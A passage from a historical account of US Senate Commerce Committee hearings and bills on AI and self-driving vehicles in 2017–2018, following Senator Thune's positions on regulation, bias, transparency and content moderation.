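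Rosenbach disagreed. When Nelson asked him at the hearing whether he thought voluntary efforts by private companies would be enough to meet the threat from Russia and other states, Rosenbach answered, "Sir, I don't." He admired the framework and wanted incentives for companies to share information about threats. In his written answer to Thune, he said a purely voluntary approach had not changed companies' behavior enough, so compliance should be mandatory "at least in some sectors" and a minimum standard for federal contractors.

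Rosenbach was the only one of the five panelists who was not there to speak for a technology company or its investors. The four more or less favorable replies are therefore weaker support for Thune's position than they look, though this does not make Rosenbach right. Rosenbach was also concerned about innovation. When Thune asked the panel what kept them up at night, Rosenbach described an attack so damaging that the country, and perhaps Congress, would react strongly enough to stifle innovation.

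In his other written questions, Thune asked all five witnesses how to attract students to cybersecurity and how to make connected devices safer without putting American companies at a disadvantage abroad. He asked Barlow and Grobman how to get the benefits of quantum computing while managing the danger to encryption. He mentioned AI in only one question. Rosenbach had testified that China's "permissive regulatory environment" was helping its financial technology companies, and Thune asked him what barriers were holding back American competitiveness "in emerging fields like AI and blockchain".

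Here Thune applied the innovation-first framing directly to AI by assuming that there were barriers and asking for examples. Rosenbach's main example was self-driving cars, which had to meet different rules in different states. He proposed uniform federal standards, written by agencies that had first gained some expertise in AI. His proposal was fairly close to what Thune was by then trying to do for cars, and some way from deregulation.

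### The self-driving car bill

On 13 June 2017 Thune, Nelson and Peters published principles for a bill on self-driving vehicles. They wanted to put safety first, remove obstacles to innovation, avoid favoring any one technology, keep federal and state responsibilities separate, strengthen cybersecurity and educate the public. The next day Thune held a hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018).

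In his opening statement, Thune repeated Urmson's point that human error caused most road deaths, and added that a self-driving car could not fall asleep, drink or send text messages. This is a good reason to want the technology, but it does not show that the cars would make fewer mistakes than human drivers. He also said that manufacturers were increasingly confident of having fully self-driving vehicles ready by 2021, which was too optimistic, at least for cars that people could buy.

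Thune wanted to resolve conflicts between the new technology and old federal standards "without weakening the important vehicle safety protections they provide". He said industry had to find ways to show that its cars were safe, and government had to admit that it "does not have all the answers" and consult outside experts. He did not use the words "artificial intelligence", but Peters, who was sitting in for Nelson, did, and predicted that the machine learning developed for cars would transform nearly every other industry.

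Rob Csongor of the chipmaker Nvidia said programmers could not write a rule for every construction zone and snowstorm, so engineers trained a neural network on large amounts of driving data and tested it. They then sent the new software to the cars, collected data from real roads and used that data to train the next version. Every car in the fleet could benefit from what one had encountered. Csongor therefore wanted to test in all the states under a single set of rules. He said new regulations were necessary but should use a human driver as the benchmark, because demanding much more could lead to deaths by delaying a safer system.

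Mitch Bainwol, who represented carmakers, asked for more exemptions from the federal vehicle standards, a clear division between federal and state powers, and new standards written with automated cars in mind. Legislators in 30 states had proposed 70 bills on the subject since January. Colleen Sheehey-Church, president of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, had lost her son in a crash caused by a drunk and drugged driver. She also thought the states should leave the cars' safety to federal experts, and she wanted cars that would never need a drunk passenger to take over.

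The exemptions were the hardest part. Existing law let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year if it could show that they were at least as safe overall as ordinary ones. Bainwol argued that regulators needed data from many more cars before they could write good standards. His argument has some merit. There was roughly one death for every 90 million miles driven on American roads, and 2,500 cars each covering 12,000 miles a year would take about three years to drive that far. A fleet of 80,000 would do it in about five weeks, but it would expose far more people to any fault that had not shown up in the smaller one.

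Thune and Peters introduced the AV START Act (S. 1885) on 28 September, three weeks after the House had passed a similar bill. They first proposed raising the limit to 50,000 vehicles per manufacturer in the first year, 75,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. The committee reduced these figures to 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000 and approved the bill by voice vote on 4 October. The bill covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Thune had wanted to include heavy trucks, but the Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, opposed this.

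The bill would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving cars in nine areas, including crash protection, cybersecurity and data recording. States would have kept their powers over licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law. Manufacturers would have had to send the Transportation Department a safety report on the same nine areas and keep a written plan for dealing with cybersecurity risks. But the department could not have delayed a car's sale to review the report.

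So the bill, unlike the NIST framework, was not purely voluntary. Thune was willing to make companies explain in writing how their cars were safe, but not to make them wait for government approval. The requirement was stricter for exempt cars, whose manufacturers still had to satisfy regulators that the design was as safe as an ordinary one.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, objected to the number of exemptions. It wanted binding minimum standards, including a "vision test" to prove that a car could detect and respond to its surroundings. The group and other critics also complained that states would lose their power to act before federal standards existed to replace theirs. This was probably the strongest objection, because writing a federal vehicle standard can take many years.

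The sponsors replied that exempt cars would have to meet the existing level of safety, that regulators could still investigate and recall defective vehicles, and that delay would also lead to deaths. These are reasonable answers to concerns about exemptions, but weaker answers to concerns about the states, because a recall comes after a car is on the road.

The bill could pass quickly only if every senator agreed, and some did not. In March 2018 five Democrats, led by Dianne Feinstein of California, wrote to the sponsors asking for stronger protections. Three of them, Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall, sat on the committee that had approved the bill. A few days later an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Thune said the crash showed the need for laws designed for self-driving vehicles, while opponents took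 it as a reason to slow down. The sponsors circulated a revised version that December and tried to attach it to a larger bill. The full Senate never voted on it, and the bill expired when the Congress ended in January 2019.

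## The hearing of December 2017 and the last year of Thune's chairmanship

The committee's second hearing on AI was on 12 December 2017, two months after members approved the self-driving car bill. Wicker presided as chairman of the Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), lists 20 senators as present. Thune and Nelson were absent. They were the only members of the full committee who did not belong to the subcommittee, though both had attended Cruz's hearing in 2016.

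Thune sent these witnesses no written questions, and the four senators who did were all Democrats. The hearing is therefore good evidence of his committee's views on AI by the end of 2017, but not of his own.

### Wicker and Schatz

Wicker said the excitement about AI was deserved. The technology could sort large amounts of data for farmers, hospitals and transport companies, and make businesses more productive and profitable. He wanted to hear how responsible design could encourage investment and keep the United States in the lead.

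He then spent longer on the dangers than Cruz had. He said developers needed representative data to keep their systems from harming vulnerable people or acting in an "unsafe, anticompetitive, or biased way". He also listed privacy, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight. But like Cruz, he still put innovation first. He presented these concerns mainly as conditions for AI's success, since it would not raise productivity unless consumers trusted it, and he asked about the best practices of companies and researchers rather than about laws.

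Schatz, the subcommittee's ranking member, found it "hard to believe" that there was no federal AI policy. He was exaggerating slightly, because the government already had guidance on self-driving cars and a plan for AI research. His main proposal was that the government should not buy or use an AI system it could not explain, especially one that made decisions about citizens' lives.

Schatz also planned a bill to create an independent federal commission on AI. The commission would advise and coordinate the 16 or more agencies that dealt with the technology, and address ethical questions that existing law left unclear. For example, employers may not ask applicants about their religion or marital status, but they could buy software that inferred both from social media. Judges may not sentence people more harshly for having relatives in jail, yet that fact could raise a defendant's computer-generated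 risk score. Schatz said that many existing statutes worked "just fine" for AI, and he did not want to replace the whole body of law.

### How much regulation the witnesses wanted

None of the five witnesses asked for a general law on AI. Cindy Bethel was a computer scientist at Mississippi State University, where her laboratory was developing robots that could enter a building ahead of a police SWAT team and report on any children inside, as well as weapons and other dangers. She said the United States could stay ahead if the government used "a light regulatory touch", but she told Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, that protecting people's data might require some regulation. She later wrote that Congress might need to set safety standards once products had been developed and tested.

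Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed new rules most firmly. *Digital Decision-Making* (Castro, 2017) describes a "precautionary principle", under which a developer must prove a new technology safe before anyone can use it. Castro preferred an "innovation principle", under which officials deal with risks as they arise or leave them to the market. He wanted regulators to look for rules that obstructed AI in transport, health care, education and finance. When Cruz asked about barriers, Castro said the country needed "fewer cops and more sandboxes", an idea similar to the bill Cruz promised in 2025.

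Edward Felten of Princeton University had worked on the White House report of October 2016 as a deputy chief technology officer under Obama. In *Digital Decision-Making*, Felten (2017) repeated the report's advice to adapt existing rules and saw no need for special rules for AI. He compared policy to driving and recommended using the accelerator and the steering wheel rather than the brakes.

Castro agreed with Felten that AI needed no special rules. Adapting existing rules works well where a regulator already exists, as in aviation. But it is less help to a defendant whose risk score comes from secret software, because no federal agency approves such software before a court uses it.

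### Explanations and secret code

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was due to take effect in May 2018. Castro said it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to have a human review them, and he objected to both. He told Wicker that a company could not lend money entirely by AI if every rejected applicant could appeal to a person. This is a real drawback, but some applicants would accept it in order to have the right to appeal.

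Victoria Espinel led BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members included Apple, IBM and Microsoft. She accepted that companies would have to give people "meaningful information" about how their systems worked, but opposed any rule that made them hand source code or algorithms to the government. Dario Gil, who ran AI research at IBM, was more willing to see explanations required in some fields. He said a doctor might have to justify a diagnosis to a regulator or a court, and would then need an explanation of the system's output.

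Felten explained that publishing a system's code and data lets outsiders check it, but the code may contain trade secrets and the data may be private. Even with full access, he noted, outsiders may not be able to understand a very large system, and its own designers may struggle to. He added that, according to computer science theory, nobody can learn everything a program will do just by examining it beforehand.

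Felten proposed borrowing a method from safety engineering. The developer would state which properties a system was designed to have, such as treating two groups equally, and under what conditions. It would then support those claims with design reviews, laboratory tests, automated analysis and monitoring while the system was in use. A regulator could check the important claims without seeing everything. He admitted that much work remained before anyone could do this routinely.

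EPIC, the privacy group that had asked the committee in 2016 to support algorithmic transparency, sent another letter, this time to Thune and Nelson, and now wrote that "Congress must regulate AI". In the letter, which the committee printed in the transcript, EPIC said that algorithms were denying people jobs, housing, insurance and credit for reasons those people could not discover. It compared the government's secret risk assessments of travelers with China's "social credit" ratings, and described its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about a company that used a secret formula to score young tennis players.

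EPIC also rejected the argument that AI was too complex for transparency. It wrote that if AI were too complex, there had to be some substitute better than testing inputs and outputs, because designing a program to evade tests was "almost trivial". It cited Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Felten's method partly answers this objection because it includes design reviews and monitoring after release, but someone outside the company would still need to be able to check the evidence. Wicker entered the letter in the record along with one from a technology trade association. As in 2016, the panel included no privacy or consumer group.

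### Bias and the police

Felten described three ways a system could become biased. It might learn from biased human decisions made in the past. Its data might contain too few examples from one group, and so it might serve that group badly. Even with ideal data, statistical effects could favor larger groups over smaller ones. He said developers could collect better data, give more weight to underrepresented people, or use algorithms that resisted bias. He reminded the senators that the usual alternative to AI was a human decision, which might be biased too.

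Castro expected companies to solve much of the problem on their own. If one lender's software kept rejecting minority applicants with good credit, he argued, a competitor could profit by lending to them. This argument has some force in lending if competitors notice the mistake and do not use similar data, but it has none in criminal courts, where defendants cannot choose another provider. In a written answer to Udall, Castro clarified that regulators would still have to enforce laws against discrimination, and suggested that companies test whether their software harmed some groups more than others.

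Schatz thought the race to adopt AI was fairly simple in agriculture and health care, "a little tricky" in defense and "extremely tricky" in criminal justice. He told Felten that he was not persuaded that programmers could remove society's worst problems from the data. Felten agreed that technology could not be the whole solution and said it could provide levers that institutions would have to pull.

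Gil began to explain that data might not represent the whole population, but Schatz interrupted to say that even perfectly accurate data could do harm. For example, a police department might load its records of past crimes into a program that predicts where crime will occur. The program would send officers back to the same neighborhood, where they would find more crime, and the new records would reinforce the next prediction. Gil replied that researchers were working on ways to make predictions without using legally protected characteristics. Schatz then asked how anyone would know what a vendor had put in a system it refused to let others inspect.

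Espinel suggested better training for data scientists, a more diverse workforce and more research. These measures might reduce bias, but she did not tell Schatz how a police department could check a system it had bought. His rule against buying systems that the government could not explain would at least have given vendors a reason to open them to inspection, but it would have covered only federal purchases, not those of most police departments.

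### Research money, jobs and big companies

The witnesses agreed most readily on public spending. Castro wanted the government to spend more on AI research and adopt a national strategy like those of Canada, Japan and China. China aimed to be the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, and its researchers had already overtaken Americans in the number of papers on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Espinel asked Congress to fund long-term, risky research that companies might avoid, and to pass Schatz's bill to open more government data to the public. Gil called public investment and policy support the "twin pillars" of American technological leadership.

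Felten made the most specific case for public funding. He said that federal funding had been roughly flat while the field grew in importance, and that companies were still hiring away academics, as Moore had warned in 2016. He argued that public money was especially important for basic research and for work on safety and accountability, which industry did not fully cover.

Castro told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that fears of mass unemployment rested largely on one flawed study. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Castro fairly criticized their list of high-risk jobs for including fashion models and barbers. He also said that the study had not been peer reviewed, but an academic journal had published it in January 2017. He described the 47 percent as jobs that would be eliminated, but Frey and Osborne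 had estimated only which jobs machines might be able to do.

Castro had also said that American occupations were changing more slowly than at any time in 165 years, which he took as a sign that technology was not destroying work. Peters saw in it a less dynamic economy, with fewer and larger companies, which he said might be one reason that wages were stagnant and inequality was growing. Castro had named Amazon as the company that used AI most and grew fastest, and Peters pointed out that shops all over the country were closing. Espinel hoped that small businesses would be able to use AI too. Peters replied that AI took a lot of capital and that a family-run store could not realistically have a system like Amazon's, but he admitted that he had no answer.

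### Cars, weapons and Skynet again

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Bethel what people still did better than self-driving cars. She said a person could adjust more quickly to something unpredictable, such as a drunk driver in the next lane. She did not think it realistic to expect fully self-driving cars to work all the time "anytime in the near future". Her forecast was more cautious than the one Thune had repeated in June.

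Wicker asked whether an AI system could launch a cyberattack without a person deciding to launch it. Gil said it was possible. Felten thought this would be a more adaptable kind of computer virus, since viruses already spread by themselves. Espinel insisted that the decision would still belong to whoever had designed the system to act on its own recommendations, which matters for assigning blame but would not make the attack easier to stop.

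Schatz asked who was setting policy on autonomous weapons in the meantime, and whether it was defense contractors or individual procurement officers. Felten did not say, but warned that letting each contractor and agency decide for itself would not serve the American people well.

Cruz repeated his question from 2016 about when Skynet would go online. Felten answered, "Hopefully never." He thought that general AI was far off and that sensible policies for current systems would also help prepare for it. Gil said that experts would put it 20 or more years away, and that this was scientists' code for "we just don't know". Felten had written that policy should concentrate on narrow AI for at least the next decade, but within six years Congress was holding hearings on chatbots that could write essays, computer programs and legal arguments.

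### The FUTURE of AI Act and Schatz's commission

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced a more modest bill than Schatz's on the day of the hearing, joined by fellow committee members Young and Markey. The FUTURE of AI Act (S. 2217) would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a federal advisory committee on AI, with members from universities, industry, civil society and labor unions. The advisory committee would have studied competitiveness, the workforce, bias, privacy and how to make AI systems accountable, then made recommendations to the secretary and Congress, but it would have had no power to make rules.

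Young told the witnesses that the purpose was to help senators understand these issues better. He also cited a forecast that AI would greatly speed up American growth, so he saw no conflict between studying the technology and promoting it. Espinel welcomed the bill on behalf of the software companies.

The Senate referred the bill to Thune's committee, which never voted on it, and it expired in January 2019. Thune bears some responsibility, since a chairman largely controls which bills his committee considers, but most bills never leave committee, and there is no sign that he opposed this one. Congress later created a similar body, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, in a defense law enacted on 1 January 2021.

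Congress did not create Schatz's independent commission. In September 2018 he and Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, introduced a narrower bill to give federal agencies more expertise in AI, and a later version became law in December 2020.

### Thune's questions to social media companies

Thune himself returned to AI in 2018, when he asked technology companies how well it could moderate users' posts. On 17 January he led a full committee hearing on terrorism and social media. Monika Bickert of Facebook testified that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material the company removed, it had found 99 percent before any user reported it, mostly with automated systems. Juniper Downs of YouTube said that machine learning had identified 98 percent of the videos the company removed for violent extremism. YouTube took down nearly 70 percent of such videos within eight hours of upload.

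These figures cover only the material that the companies removed and do not show how much they missed. Thune raised an example of this problem when he asked Downs why a bomb-making video linked to the 2017 Manchester Arena attack kept reappearing on YouTube. She answered that the company was catching new copies quickly.

On 10 April 2018 the Commerce and Judiciary Committees jointly questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Thune said it could be hard to tell hate speech from legitimate political argument, especially when a company relied on AI for the initial detection. He asked how Facebook drew the line.

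Zuckerberg repeated the 99 percent figure for terrorist material but said that hate speech was much harder, because it depended on nuances of language. He was optimistic that AI tools could handle some of those nuances in five to ten years. Until then, he said, the error rate would be higher than he liked. Facebook would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. The following month, Facebook reported that its software had found only 38 percent of the hate speech the company removed in early 2018.

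Here Thune was asking about AI's mistakes rather than obstacles to its use, so the innovation-first framing does not describe these questions well. But the questions concerned a few very large companies and what those companies allowed people to say. They do not show that he had become more worried about AI in general.

### The Griffiths appointment and Thune's later views

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body to review advances in AI and machine learning and advise on how the United States should use them for its security. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Thune could choose one of its 15 members, and on 16 November he picked José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University. He praised her work on education and research in computer science and cybersecurity, and on developing a "tech-enabled workforce"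 (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Selects Dakota State University President Griffiths to Serve*, 2018). He had been interested in the same subjects in 2017. Horvitz, Moore and Chien, three of the four witnesses from November 2016, also became members. In 2021 the commission recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

Thune gave up the chairmanship in January 2019 and took over Wicker's old subcommittee. That June he held a hearing on how internet platforms use AI to hold people's attention. He warned of "real risks" and said he was writing a bill to let people use a platform without algorithms driven by their personal data (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Presses Experts on Companies' Use of Technology*, 2019). In a Senate speech on 28 November 2023, he noted that most people already dealt with AI every day through shopping, films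 and social media (Thune, 2024). He and Klobuchar had just introduced an AI bill that would have required companies to certify that their riskiest systems met federal standards. In July 2025 Thune, by then majority leader, voted with the majority when the Senate decided 99 to 1 to drop from a budget bill a measure to discourage states from regulating AI.
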